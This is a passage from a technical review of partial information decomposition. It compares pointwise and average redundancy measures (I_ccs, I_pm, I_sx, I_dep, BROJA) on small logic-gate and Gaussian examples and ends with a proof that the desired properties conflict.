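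In *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, Finn and Lizier (2018) argue for this approach with an example in which Y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. A coin toss decides which source shows the value of Y, and the other source shows 0. A 0 leaves the odds even, so on each trial one source provides the full bit and the other provides nothing. They conclude that each source has 0.5 bit of unique information and that there is no redundancy, and all three pointwise definitions give this result. BROJA finds no unique information, because the channels from Y to the two sources are identical, and gives 0.5 bit of redundancy and 0.5 bit of synergy. A defender of BROJA can reply that an observer who must choose one source before the trial does equally well with either.

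### I_ccs

The local co-information looks like a natural measure of overlap, but it equals redundancy minus synergy for that outcome, just as the ordinary co-information does on average. Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, proposed keeping it only where its sign has a clear meaning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the true distribution with the one that has the highest entropy among those with certain marginals in common with it.
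2. For each outcome, calculate i(x1;y), i(x2;y), i(x1,x2;y) and the local co-information.
3. Keep the local co-information if all four numbers have the same sign, and otherwise set it to zero.
4. Average the result over all outcomes.

The sources share information if all four numbers are positive and misinformation if all four are negative. If both sources are informative but the local co-information is negative, they provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone, which Ince counts as synergy. If one source is informative and the other misleading, they share neither information nor misinformation.

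Only the all-zero outcome of the AND gate passes the test, so R = 1/4 × 0.415 = 0.104 bit. Each input then has 0.208 bit of unique information, and the synergy is 0.292 bit.

The literature also contains a value of 0.242 bit, because Ince changed the first step. The 2016 preprint preserved only the two source-target marginals, following Bertschinger and colleagues. The distribution with the highest entropy then makes the inputs independent given the output. It assigns probability 1/12 to two inputs of 1 with an output of 0, which the real gate never produces, and raises the probability of the all-zero outcome to 1/3. Two inputs of 1 no longer guarantee an output of 1, so their joint information about that output falls from 2 bits to 1.585 and the local co-information rises from 0 to 0.415. Two outcomes now pass the test, and R = (1/3 + 1/4) × 0.415 = 0.242 bit.

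The 2017 journal version of I_ccs, reprinted in *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from MultiSource Interactions*, also preserves the joint distribution of the sources. With two sources, this fixes all three pairwise marginals. Only the AND gate's own distribution has these marginals, so the first step changes nothing and R is 0.104 bit. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2017) report the same value in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, and *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) uses the same constraints for Gaussian variables. Ince still allows the older constraints for readers who prefer the decision-theoretic account of unique information, so papers using I_ccs need to state which version they use.

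Ince changed the constraints because of the argument from games. The 2017 version uses a system in which both inputs are 0 half the time, and Y is then 0. The rest of the time, exactly one input is 1, and Y is 1. Two players each see one input, guess that Y equals it, and earn the stake if they are right. The player who sees X1 may double the stake for both, and does so on seeing a 1. The other player's input is then 0, so that player loses every doubled round. The first player averages 1 point per round and the second averages 0.75. The players would always tie if the inputs always agreed, which is possible with the same source-target marginals. I_ccs accordingly gives each input 0.311 bit of unique information here, while BROJA counts the 0.311 bit as redundancy.

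I_ccs can also give more redundancy than BROJA. In the three-valued example of the previous section, BROJA's redundancy of 0.252 bit is the average of all the local co-informations. The one for Y = 0 is negative and contributes −0.138 bit. I_ccs leaves it out, which raises the redundancy to 0.390 bit and the synergy from zero to 0.138 bit.

Finn and Lizier object that the sign test does not separate redundancy from synergy. A local co-information of 0.4 bit could be 0.4 bit of redundancy and no synergy, or 1 bit of redundancy and 0.6 bit of synergy. Counting all 0.4 bit as redundancy assumes that the outcome has no synergy. The sign test removes the clearest confusions, but it is a convention that does not follow from the PID equations.

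### I_pm

Finn and Lizier avoid the problem of mixed signs by splitting the pointwise information into two parts that are never negative:

i(x;y) = log₂ 1/p(x) − log₂ 1/p(x|y).

They call the first term the specificity of x. It is high for improbable values, which rule out a lot of what could have happened. The second term, the ambiguity, is high if x was improbable given the y that occurred, so that seeing x also ruled out much of the probability of the true value. The redundancy of an outcome is the smallest specificity of any source minus the smallest ambiguity of any source:

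r = min log₂ 1/p(xᵢ) − min log₂ 1/p(xᵢ|y).

The two minima need not come from the same source.

Both inputs of the AND gate are fair bits, so the specificity is always 1 bit. If Y = 1, both inputs are certain to be 1, the ambiguity is zero and r is 1 bit. If Y = 0, an input of 0 has conditional probability 2/3 and an ambiguity of 0.585 bit, while an input of 1 has conditional probability 1/3 and an ambiguity of 1.585 bits. At least one input is 0 whenever Y = 0, so the smaller ambiguity is 0.585 bit and r is 0.415 bit. On average,

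R = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.561 bit.

Each input provides only 0.311 bit in total, so each has −0.25 bit of unique information, and the synergy is 0.75 bit. The negative values come from the outcomes in which the inputs differ. In those outcomes, the input that equals 1 has −0.585 bit of pointwise information. The shared part is +0.415 bit, so the unique part is −1 bit. This happens to each input one time in four, so its unique information averages −0.25 bit.

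Finn and Lizier defend the minima with a betting argument. Four equally likely horses run a race at fair odds, and a gambler bets all their money across the horses in proportion to each horse's probability of winning. If two of the horses are black and two have female jockeys, a tip that the winner is black doubles the gambler's money, as does a tip that the winner's jockey is a woman. The payoff depends only on how much probability the tip removes from the losing horses and from the winner, not on which losers it rules out. Finn and Lizier conclude that the two tips provide the same information about the winner.

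But a gambler with both tips may know the winner and quadruple their money, while hearing one tip twice only doubles it. The equal payoffs show only that the tips are worth the same amount, which is also all that I_min established about its sources. The objection of Harder and colleagues to I_min therefore also applies to I_pm, at the level of single outcomes.

### I_sx

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, take the shared information to be the content of a single statement: X1 took its observed value or X2 took its observed value (or both). Anyone who sees either source can confirm the statement, so it contains nothing that only one source provides. Conversely, whatever follows from each observation separately also follows from the statement. The redundancy of an outcome is the pointwise information that the statement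 provides about the target:

r = log₂ [ p(y | X1 = x1 or X2 = x2) / p(y) ].

Makkeh and colleagues named the measure after "shared exclusions", because the statement rules out only what both observations rule out. In the AND gate it always leaves three of the four input pairs:

| X1, X2, Y | Statement | Input pairs left | Probability of the actual Y | r, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | X1 = 0 or X2 = 0 | 00, 01, 10 | rises from 3/4 to 1 | 0.415 |
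| 0, 1, 0 | X1 = 0 or X2 = 1 | 00, 01, 11 | falls from 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| 1, 0, 0 | X1 = 1 or X2 = 0 | 00, 10, 11 | falls from 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| 1, 1, 1 | X1 = 1 or X2 = 1 | 01, 10, 11 | rises from 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.415 |

The average is R = 0.123 bit, which leaves 0.189 bit of unique information for each input and 0.311 bit of synergy.

For XOR, the redundancy itself is negative. If both inputs are 1, the statement leaves the pairs 11, 10 and 01, and only 11 gives the true output of 0. The probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so r is −0.585 bit, and by symmetry it is the same for every outcome. Each input then has +0.585 bit of unique information, because its total information about the output is zero, and the synergy is 0.415 bit. Every non-negative definition, as well as I_ccs and I_pm, gives XOR 1 bit of synergy and zero for the other terms.

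A negative average redundancy is puzzling because someone who kept receiving misleading statements would learn to reverse them. Makkeh and colleagues reply that the recipient must not know that both halves of the statement are true. They imagine a channel that picks at random among true statements of this form, including those with only one true half. In XOR, each of the four outcomes has three such statements, which gives twelve cases. The recipient's best guess is right in eight of them and wrong in the four where both halves are true, and I_sx averages over only those four. The negative value is therefore coherent, but it describes a subset of messages that the recipient cannot identify.

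### I_dep

James and colleagues define unique information by adding dependencies to a model one at a time. Two sources and a target have three pairwise dependencies: X1 with Y, X2 with Y, and X1 with X2. A model can include any combination of these, which gives eight models. The true distribution, which includes any three-way interaction, is a ninth. Each of the eight is the highest-entropy distribution that matches the true marginals of the single variables and the chosen pairs, so it contains no structure beyond the chosen dependencies. The models form a lattice in which each step upwards adds a dependency.

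The next step is to calculate I(X1,X2;Y) in every model. There are four places in the lattice where one can add the dependency between X1 and Y, and the unique information of X1 is the smallest of the four gains. For the AND gate, in bits:

| Dependencies already in the model | I(X1,X2;Y) before | I(X1,X2;Y) after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| X1 with X2 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
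| X2 with Y | 0.311 | 0.541 | 0.230 |
| X2 with Y, X1 with X2 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |

The smallest gain is 0.230 bit, so R is 0.082 bit and S is 0.270 bit.

James and colleagues showed that one of the last two gains is always the smallest. Both equal the total information in some model minus I(X2;Y), which gives the synergy a simple form. Let A be the model with only the two source-target dependencies and B the model with all three pairwise dependencies. Then

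S = I(X1,X2;Y) − min( I_A(X1,X2;Y), I_B(X1,X2;Y) ).

Synergy is thus the part of the total information missing from the less informative of the two models. Swapping X1 and X2 doesn't change the formula, so U1 and U2 give the same redundancy, as the PID equations require.

In the AND gate, A is the less informative model. It has no direct dependency between the inputs, but they are still correlated because both depend on the output. Their mutual information in this model is 0.082 bit, which equals the redundancy. James and colleagues explain that independent inputs can be redundant because their relations to the output are so similar that a model containing only those relations makes the inputs correlated.

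I_dep can give a lower redundancy than BROJA because B depends on the actual relation between the sources. If the sources always agreed, adding the dependency between X1 and Y after the other two would add no information, and X1's unique information would be zero.

James and colleagues concede that I_dep has no clear practical meaning in some cases. In Finn and Lizier's example, where a coin toss decides which source shows the target, I_dep assigns 0.25 bit to each of the four atoms. This value is the smallest gain in the lattice, but it has no interpretation in terms of a decision problem or similar task.

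For the AND gate the definitions compare as follows, in bits:

| | R | U1 and U2 (each) | S | Synergy as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 33% |
| I_ccs | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 36% |
| I_sx | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 38% |
| I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| I_pm | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 92% |

I_dep, I_ccs and I_sx give similar values for this gate despite their different constructions, but the similarity is specific to this gate. For XOR, I_sx differs from the other two by more than half a bit.

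### What negative atoms mean

Finn and Lizier's main example of a negative atom has a fair bit as the target. X1 is an exact copy of it, and X2 is a copy that is wrong one time in four. X2 has 0.189 bit about the target and adds nothing to X1, so the admissible range has zero width and all non-negative definitions, including I_dep, agree. The pointwise definitions agree neither with them nor with each other:

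| | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative definition | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |
| I_ccs | 0.439 | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| I_sx | 0.557 | 0.443 | −0.368 | 0.368 |
| I_pm | 1 | 0 | −0.811 | 0.811 |

The case for negative atoms is that X2 differs from X1 only in its errors. When X2 is right, it points to the same value as X1, so this part is shared. When X2 is wrong, it misleads in a way that X1 does not, so the misinformation is unique to X2. A non-negative definition gives only the net 0.189 bit and does not show the errors. Ince adds that mutual information as a whole is guaranteed to be non-negative on average, but its parts are not.

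I_pm and I_sx both divide pointwise information into an informative and a misinformative component, and each component has its own lattice with non-negative atoms. A negative atom is the difference between two non-negative amounts, so an analyst can report both amounts instead of only their difference.

The argument against negative atoms is that they distort other atoms. In this example U2 + S equals I(X2;Y|X1), which is zero because X1 already determines the target, so any negative unique information in X2 forces an equal amount of positive synergy. I_pm gives 0.811 bit of synergy, even though X2 adds no information about the target once X1 is known. Ince noticed the same effect in a similar example in a 2016 preprint and found the positive synergy hard to interpret, since it was there only to balance the sum. The preprint proposed setting negative atoms to zero, but the 2017 version dropped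 the proposal and defended negative atoms.

One of Finn and Lizier's own tables contains a more extreme case, in which X1 is again an exact copy of the target but X2 is now an unrelated coin toss. I_pm gives 1 bit of redundancy, −1 bit of unique information for the coin and 1 bit of synergy. The same calculation with I_sx gives 0.415, −0.415 and 0.415 bit. If a constant replaces the coin, all three atoms are zero under both measures, although neither a constant nor an unrelated coin gives any information about the target. I_ccs and I_dep give zero for all three atoms with either the coin or the constant.

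Finn and Lizier's account of misinformation applies to this result. The coin toss excludes half of the total probability, as X1 does, but the excluded half is split equally between the true and false values of the target. Its specificity overlaps with that of X1, and its unique ambiguity cancels the gain. The accounting is consistent, but it departs from the ordinary meanings of "redundancy" and "synergy". Under I_pm and I_sx, either can be positive even when the second source is unrelated to the target. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know which parts of a system share or combine information.

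### What each definition can be used for

I_dep gives a complete decomposition only for two sources. With more sources, I_dep, like BROJA, gives only the unique information of one source relative to all the others taken jointly. I_dep changes continuously with the probabilities, but its slope can jump where the smallest gain moves to a different place in the lattice. James and colleagues consider such jumps natural when the character of the system changes.

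The pointwise definitions apply to any number of sources. I_pm takes its minima over a longer list, and I_ccs requires the signs to agree for all sources. For I_sx, the statement joins the groups with "or" and the members of each group with "and". For example, the redundancy between X1 and the pair (X2,X3) is the information in the statement that X1 took its observed value or X2 and X3 both took theirs. The number of atoms still grows as fast as before. I_pm and I_sx satisfy the target chain rule, but I_ccs does not.

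Because these definitions assign a value to each outcome, researchers can track redundancy and synergy from moment to moment in a recording, or compare them across individual inputs to a network. The drawback is that adding a source can increase redundancy, which violates Williams and Beer's monotonicity axiom. For I_sx, Makkeh and colleagues proved that the informative and misinformative components each satisfy the axiom and only their difference violates it.

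I_sx is also useful for training neural networks. They usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to the slope of an objective function. I_min, MMI and I_pm contain minima, whose slope can jump, and I_ccs has a cut-off where the signs change. I_sx uses only sums, ratios and logarithms of probabilities, so its atoms have a well-defined slope wherever all the probabilities are positive. Gradient descent can therefore train a neuron to increase or reduce a chosen atom. Makkeh and colleagues suggested a layered network in which one group of neurons sends the redundancy between sensory and contextual inputs down to lower layers and another sends the synergy between them up.

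## Small systems on which the definitions give different answers

Two definitions of PID can disagree on recorded data because of estimation error or because they measure different things. In a system of a few bits with known probabilities, there is nothing to estimate, so any disagreement comes from the definitions. Six such systems distinguish the main definitions, and in all of them the input bits are fair and independent of each other.

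- **XOR:** Y is 1 if X1 and X2 differ, and 0 otherwise.
- **Two-bit copy:** Y is the pair (X1,X2).
- **Shared bit plus XOR:** X1 is (a,b), X2 is (a,c), and Y is (a, b XOR c).
- **AND:** Y is 1 only if both inputs are 1.
- **Sum:** Y is X1 + X2, which can be 0, 1 or 2.
- **Pointwise unique:** Y is 1 or 2. A coin toss decides which source shows the value of Y, and the other source shows 0.

Each cell gives the redundancy and then the synergy, in bits:

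| | I_min and MMI | BROJA | I_dep | I_ccs | I_pm | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | −0.585 / 0.415 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.415 / 0.415 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.415 / 0.415 |
| AND | 0.311 / 0.5 | 0.311 / 0.5 | 0.082 / 0.270 | 0.104 / 0.292 | 0.561 / 0.75 | 0.123 / 0.311 |
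| Sum | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.189 / 0.689 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 | −0.085 / 0.415 |
| Pointwise unique | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The definitions also rank the systems differently. Under MMI the two-bit copy has twice as much synergy as the AND gate, but under I_ccs the copy has none and the AND gate has 0.292 bit. I_pm assigns more redundancy to the AND gate than any other definition does, but assigns none to the pointwise unique system. So no fixed correction could convert one definition's results into another's.

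Most of the conflicts arise because the definitions answer three questions differently. Do two sources share information whenever they provide the same amount, or only when they provide the same content? May the amount they share depend on how the sources relate to each other? Should a definition measure sharing for each outcome or on average?

The definitions disagree least on XOR. Its admissible range has zero width, so only a definition that allows negative atoms can depart from the usual answer of 1 bit of synergy. I_sx does, because learning that X1 or X2 took its observed value makes the true output less likely, so the redundancy is negative. Makkeh and colleagues point out that this negative redundancy is counted once, but each input's unique information has to cancel it, which leaves less than 1 bit for the synergy.

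I_pm gives the usual answer for XOR through a different kind of cancellation. Finn and Lizier find that every outcome has 1 bit of redundant specificity and 1 bit of redundant ambiguity, because each input rules out half of the total probability and half of the probability of the true output.

I_sx assigns 0.415 bit of synergy to both XOR and the two-bit copy. The XOR output is unpredictable without both inputs, but the copy's output is just the two inputs side by side. A positive I_sx synergy therefore doesn't show that a system combines its inputs.

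### The same amount or the same content

In the two-bit copy, the sources hold different bits, while in the shared bit plus XOR, they hold the same bit and a further bit requires both sources. The two systems have the same three mutual informations. MMI uses nothing else, so it has to give them the same atoms. I_min, I_pm and I_sx use more of the joint distribution, but each also gives the two systems identical atoms. Only BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs distinguish them.

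I_ccs finds the shared bit because it first replaces the true distribution with the highest-entropy one that has the same pairwise marginals. In the shared-bit system, this removes the XOR, which doesn't affect any pairwise marginal. Each source then provides 1 bit, and the two together also provide only 1 bit, so the overlap is 1 bit. With the true distribution, the local co-information would be zero in every outcome, and I_ccs would miss the shared bit.

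I_pm computes redundancy as redundant specificity minus redundant ambiguity. In the two-bit copy, these are 1 bit and 0 bits. In the shared-bit system, they are 2 bits and 1 bit. The redundancy is 1 bit in both systems, so an analyst who reports only the redundancy cannot tell them apart.

Bertschinger and colleagues also list a system that contains one bit of each kind of information. The target has four bits: one that both sources hold, one that only the first source holds, one that only the second holds, and the XOR of two further bits, one in each source. BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs give 1 bit for each of the four atoms. I_min, MMI and I_pm give 2 bits of redundancy, 2 bits of synergy and no unique information, because they match one private bit against the other. I_sx gives 1.193 bits of redundancy, 1.193 bits of synergy and 0.807 bits of unique information for each source.

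The definitions differ here in how they treat the two private bits. Anyone who thinks two independent bits have nothing in common will reject the values given by I_min, MMI and I_pm. Whether that view is right depends on how one interprets the two-bit copy.

### Two readings of the two-bit copy

On one reading, the target consists of two labelled bits. X1 supplies the first and X2 the second, so each source has 1 bit of unique information. James and colleagues call this the more intuitive view. Liardi and colleagues give a practical case in which two time series each depend strongly on their own past and hardly at all on each other. If the sources are the present states and the target is the joint next state, one would expect high unique information and little redundancy.

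On the other reading, the target is a single symbol with four values, A, B, C and D:

| X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | C |
| 1 | 1 | D |

The probabilities do not single out a "first bit" of this symbol. Re-encoding invariance is the requirement that relabelling outcomes leaves every atom unchanged. Matthias and colleagues illustrate it with the same kind of recoding, between four numbers and four two-bit strings. Liardi and colleagues report that all 19 measures in their review satisfy this requirement.

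Finn and Lizier use their four-horse race to show how much the first reading depends on the choice of labels. The jockeys also wear red or green jerseys, and the jersey is the XOR of the horse's colour and the jockey's sex, so any two of the three attributes identify the winner. Let X1 be the winning horse's colour and X2 its jockey's sex. If we describe the winner by colour and sex, each source supplies one component. If we describe the winner by colour and jersey, X2 provides no information about either component separately, although it still provides 1 bit about the winner. The race and its probabilities are the same in both cases, so picturing the sources as separate wires isn't enough to determine what they share.

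This argument undermines one reason for saying that the redundancy is zero, but it doesn't show that the redundancy is positive. BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs depend only on probabilities and give zero under every labelling. BROJA can do this because its underlying decision problem doesn't need labels. Someone who sees X1 can always win a bet on whether Y is A or B, while someone who sees X2 wins only half the time. The advantage reverses when the bet is on whether Y is A or C.

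*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) likewise applies independent identity to any target that determines both sources and is determined by them. Independent identity requires that independent sources share nothing about their pair, so under this version the two sources share nothing about the four-valued symbol either.

The argument for positive redundancy is based on what each source rules out. If Y is A, X1 rules out C and D, and X2 rules out B and D, so both rule out D. Excluding D alone raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bit, which is the redundancy under I_sx. I_pm gives a full bit, which requires the stronger claim that two exclusions are the same whenever they remove equal amounts of probability, even if they remove different values.

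One difficulty with the smaller figure is that neither observer can identify the common exclusion. Someone who sees X1 = 0 can rule out C and D but doesn't know which of them the other observer also rules out. It is D if X2 = 0 and C if X2 = 1. Kolchinsky's measure requires a variable that can be obtained from each source separately, so it gives zero. A defender of I_sx can reply that in every outcome there is a value that both observers rule out, whether or not they know which one it is. This reply is coherent, but it makes redundancy a fact about the pair of observations that neither observer could use.

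Liardi and colleagues also describe a way to keep the two labelled bits by giving up re-encoding invariance. Chicharro argued that redundancy arising from a mechanism depends on what the target is made of, so the meaning of its parts should be taken into account. The two-bit copy and the four-valued symbol could then have different decompositions even though their probabilities match. The drawback is that a researcher would have to justify a particular description of the target before calculating anything.

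In the classification by Liardi and colleagues, 13 of the 19 measures assign zero redundancy to the two-bit copy. The six that assign it some redundancy include I_min and MMI, which is the most widely used measure for time series.

### Whether the relation between the sources matters

In the AND gate and the sum, the two inputs are independent but have the same statistical relation to the output. BROJA, I_min and MMI therefore assign no unique information to either input. I_dep and I_ccs also depend on how the inputs relate to each other, and they assign much less redundancy.

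In the sum, Y is 1 if the inputs differ. Neither input alone changes the probability of this value from 1/2, but both together make it certain, so the whole bit is synergy. If the inputs agree, Y is 0 or 2, and each input alone provides 1 bit while both together provide 2 bits. Each case happens half the time, so every non-negative definition counts at least 0.5 bit as synergy. The definitions disagree about how to divide the remaining 1 bit of the 1.5-bit total.

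I_ccs counts this remaining bit as unique information, half from each input. BROJA, I_min, MMI and I_pm count half of it as redundancy and half as additional synergy. I_dep counts 0.189 bit as redundancy, another 0.189 bit as additional synergy, and the rest as unique information. Synergy therefore makes up 33% of the total under I_ccs, 46% under I_dep and 67% under BROJA. I_sx falls outside the admissible range because, when the inputs differ, the statement it conditions on lowers the probability of the true sum from 1/2 to 1/3.

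A variation on the pointwise unique system isolates the effect of the relation between the sources. The target is again 1 or 2, and each source shows it half the time and shows 0 otherwise. In the original system exactly one source shows the target. In a second version each source has its own coin, so the target may appear in both sources, one or neither. In a third version one coin governs both sources, which are then always identical. Someone who sees only one source cannot tell which version is in use. The redundancy in each version, in bits, is:

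| | Exactly one shows the target | Separate coins | One coin for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I_dep | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| I_ccs, I_pm | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| I_sx | 0 | 0.382 | 0.5 |

Definitions that depend only on the source-target marginals must give the same redundancy in every column. For I_ccs and I_pm, redundancy equals the probability that both sources show the target. I_dep gives the same answer in the first two columns because its synergy depends on the less informative of two models, which in both columns is the one where the sources are independent given the target. This model does not depend on how the real sources relate to each other.

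Lyu and colleagues use that model in every case. They keep the two source-target marginals, make the sources independent given the target, and define X1's unique information as I(X1;Y|X2) in the resulting distribution. The redundancy is then the mutual information between the sources in that distribution. Their formula needs no optimisation and gives the same values as I_dep for all six systems in the first table.

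Lyu and colleagues' formula differs from I_dep when the sources are identical. In the version with one coin, it gives 0.25 bit of redundancy, 0.25 bit of unique information to each source and −0.25 bit of synergy. Liardi and colleagues regard unique information in two identical sources as a major shortcoming. Lyu and colleagues can still say that the formula meets their axioms, because their version of monotonicity omits the rule that adding a copy of a source leaves redundancy unchanged, and they do not require synergy to be non-negative. The formula gives the AND gate low redundancy while ignoring the relation between its inputs, but the same approach produces unique information and negative synergy when the sources are identical.

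The field is almost evenly divided on this question, with Liardi and colleagues counting nine of the 19 measures as depending only on the source-target marginals. Which answer is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to know. BROJA's answer is appropriate for deciding which of two sensors to buy, because only each sensor's relation to the target matters. But if the researcher wants to know whether two parts of an existing system duplicate each other, the most relevant evidence is how the parts relate to each other, which BROJA ignores.

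### Outcome by outcome or on average

In the original pointwise unique system, I_min, MMI and BROJA give only redundancy and synergy, while the three pointwise definitions give only unique information. In both cases the atoms add up to 1 bit.

Finn and Lizier blame the assumption about marginals for the first result. Under this assumption, two sources are interchangeable when their probabilities match, even if they never provide information in the same outcome. In their view, a measure can capture "the same information" only if it compares what the sources provide in each outcome.

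BROJA's synergy is the harder part to defend. In every outcome one source shows the target by itself, so nobody ever has to combine two observations to work it out. The synergy arises because a second source raises the chance of seeing the target from 50% to 100%. For the same reason, BROJA gives 0.25 bit of synergy in the version with separate coins, where a second source raises that chance from 50% to 75%.

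The reply is that information is a property of a source used repeatedly, and on average the second source adds something that no single source chosen in advance could provide. On this account, synergy means the benefit of having both sources, whether or not their values have to be combined. This meaning is consistent, but weaker than the one suggested by encryption or XOR. A reader who sees "0.5 bit of synergy" in a BROJA analysis cannot tell which kind of synergy produced that number.

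Definitions that measure redundancy outcome by outcome can still differ in what they count as shared. I_ccs, I_pm and I_sx all give zero redundancy for the original pointwise unique system, but I_sx differs from the other two when each source has its own coin. In the two-bit copy, both sources provide 1 bit in every outcome, yet the three definitions give redundancies of 0, 1 and 0.415 bit, respectively. An outcome-by-outcome definition therefore also needs a rule for when equal amounts of information count as the same information.

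The 0.25 bit that I_dep gives each atom comes from comparing the true system with one in which the sources have separate coins, where the total information falls from 1 bit to 0.75. The value lies halfway between the two positions without being a compromise between them.

### Two Gaussian signals added together

The same conflict occurs with continuous variables. Let X1 and X2 be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let Y be their sum plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. This resembles two components of a network that each add their output to a shared signal.

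The variance of Y is 3. Knowing X1 reduces it to 2, and knowing both sources reduces it to 1. For Gaussian variables the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances:

I(X1;Y) = I(X2;Y) = ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.292 bit

I(X1,X2;Y) = ½ log₂ 3 = 0.792 bit

The co-information is 0.292 + 0.292 − 0.792 = −0.208 bit after rounding. The redundancy can therefore range from 0 to 0.292 bit, and the synergy from 0.208 to 0.5 bit.

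Even the lowest synergy value is positive, although the system only adds its inputs. To someone who sees only X1, X2 is extra noise. Once X2 is known, this noise disappears and X1 provides 0.5 bit instead of 0.292. The gain of 0.208 bit is the minimum synergy. It does not imply that the sources influence each other or that the target depends on a product or other non-linear combination of them.

MMI gives the highest synergy, 0.5 bit, or 63% of the total. I_min and BROJA give the same value, as they always do for two Gaussian sources and a single-number target. A definition that gives independent sources no redundancy, such as Goodwell and Kumar's, gives the lowest synergy, 26% of the total.

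I_dep, which researchers have extended to Gaussian variables, falls between them. In its model with only the two source-target dependencies, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 1/3, because each has a correlation of 1/√3 with Y. The redundancy equals the mutual information between X1 and X2 in this model, 0.085 bit. The synergy is then 0.292 bit, or 37% of the total.

The gap between the definitions depends on the noise. The percentages in this table are shares of the total information:

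| Variance of the noise | Total information, in bits | Lowest admissible synergy | I_dep synergy | MMI synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.196 | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.792 | 26% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.132 | 5% | 8% | 52% |

With more noise, how informative one source is depends less on whether the other is known. Their contributions become almost additive. In the last row, each source provides 0.063 bit alone and the two together provide 0.132 bit. The lowest admissible synergy therefore approaches zero. The MMI share approaches one half because MMI counts one source's whole contribution as redundancy and the rest, which is almost the same amount, as synergy.

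The last row also describes any two components in a sum of twelve independent Gaussian components of equal variance, with the other ten acting as the noise. Under MMI, 52% of the information each pair carries about the sum is synergy, although the system only adds the components.

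## Proofs that the desired properties cannot all hold

Every definition described so far gives an awkward answer in at least one small system. Better formulas could remove some of these problems but not all, because several properties that people want from a decomposition contradict each other. In 2014, Rauh and colleagues proved the best-known conflict, which requires at least three sources. Matthias and colleagues strengthened that proof and found another conflict that arises with only two sources.

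### The properties, stated formally

- **Local positivity:** every atom is at least zero.
- **Independent identity:** if I(X1;X2) = 0, then I∩(X1,X2; (X1,X2)) = 0.
- **Full identity:** I∩(X1,X2; (X1,X2)) = I(X1;X2), whether or not the sources are independent.
- **Re-encoding invariance:** I∩(X1,...,Xn; Y) = I∩(f1(X1),...,fn(Xn); g(Y)) for all one-to-one functions f1, ..., fn and g.
- **Target chain rule:** I∩(X1,...,Xn; (Y1,Y2)) = I∩(X1,...,Xn; Y1) + I∩(X1,...,Xn; Y2|Y1).

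The last term of the chain rule is an average, like conditional mutual information. It is the redundancy about Y2 in the conditional distribution given Y1 = y1, averaged over the values y1 with weights p(y1).

Unlike local positivity, re-encoding invariance and the target chain rule, the two identity properties do not extend a property of mutual information. Harder and colleagues proposed full identity because I_min assigns one bit of redundancy to the two-bit copy, and Ince later weakened it to cover only independent sources. With two sources, full identity means the sources have no synergy about their own pair, because S = H(X1,X2) − H(X1) − H(X2) + R is zero exactly when R = I(X1;X2).

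### Three bits in a two-bit target

Matthias and colleagues sharpened a theorem by Rauh and colleagues to show that local positivity, independent identity and re-encoding invariance cannot all hold with three or more sources.

The proof uses a system called the XOR copy. X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, X3 is their XOR, and the target is all three, Y = (X1,X2,X3). Only the outcomes 000, 011, 101 and 110 are possible, each with probability 1/4, so the target has 2 bits of entropy. Each source provides 1 bit about it. Three 1-bit contributions cannot fit into 2 bits without overlapping, but independent identity and re-encoding invariance forbid any overlap. In detail, with Π for the value of an atom:

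1. The three mutual informations I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y) and I(X3;Y) add up to 3 bits. The sources together provide 2 bits, so the difference is 1 bit.
2. The sum of the three mutual informations counts an atom once for every source that provides it alone, while the total counts every atom once. In the difference, the six atoms that exactly one source provides alone cancel out. The atoms that two sources each provide alone remain once, and the atom that all three provide alone remains twice. The eight atoms that no source provides alone appear with a minus sign. If N is the sum of those eight, then Π({1}{2}) + Π({1}{3}) + Π({2}{3}) + 2Π({1}{2}{3}) − N = 1.
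3. By local positivity N is at least zero, so at least one of the four overlap atoms in this equation must be positive.
4. X1 and X2 are independent, so independent identity gives I∩(X1,X2; (X1,X2)) = 0.
5. X1 and X2 determine X3, so Y is just a relabelling of the pair (X1,X2): 00 becomes 000, 01 becomes 011, 10 becomes 101 and 11 becomes 110. By re-encoding invariance, I∩(X1,X2;Y) = 0. Any two of the three sources are independent and determine the third, so the same holds for the other two pairs.
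6. I∩(X1,X2;Y) is the sum of Π({1}{2}) and Π({1}{2}{3}). Two non-negative numbers that add up to zero are both zero. Applied to all three pairs, this makes all four overlap atoms zero, which contradicts step 3.

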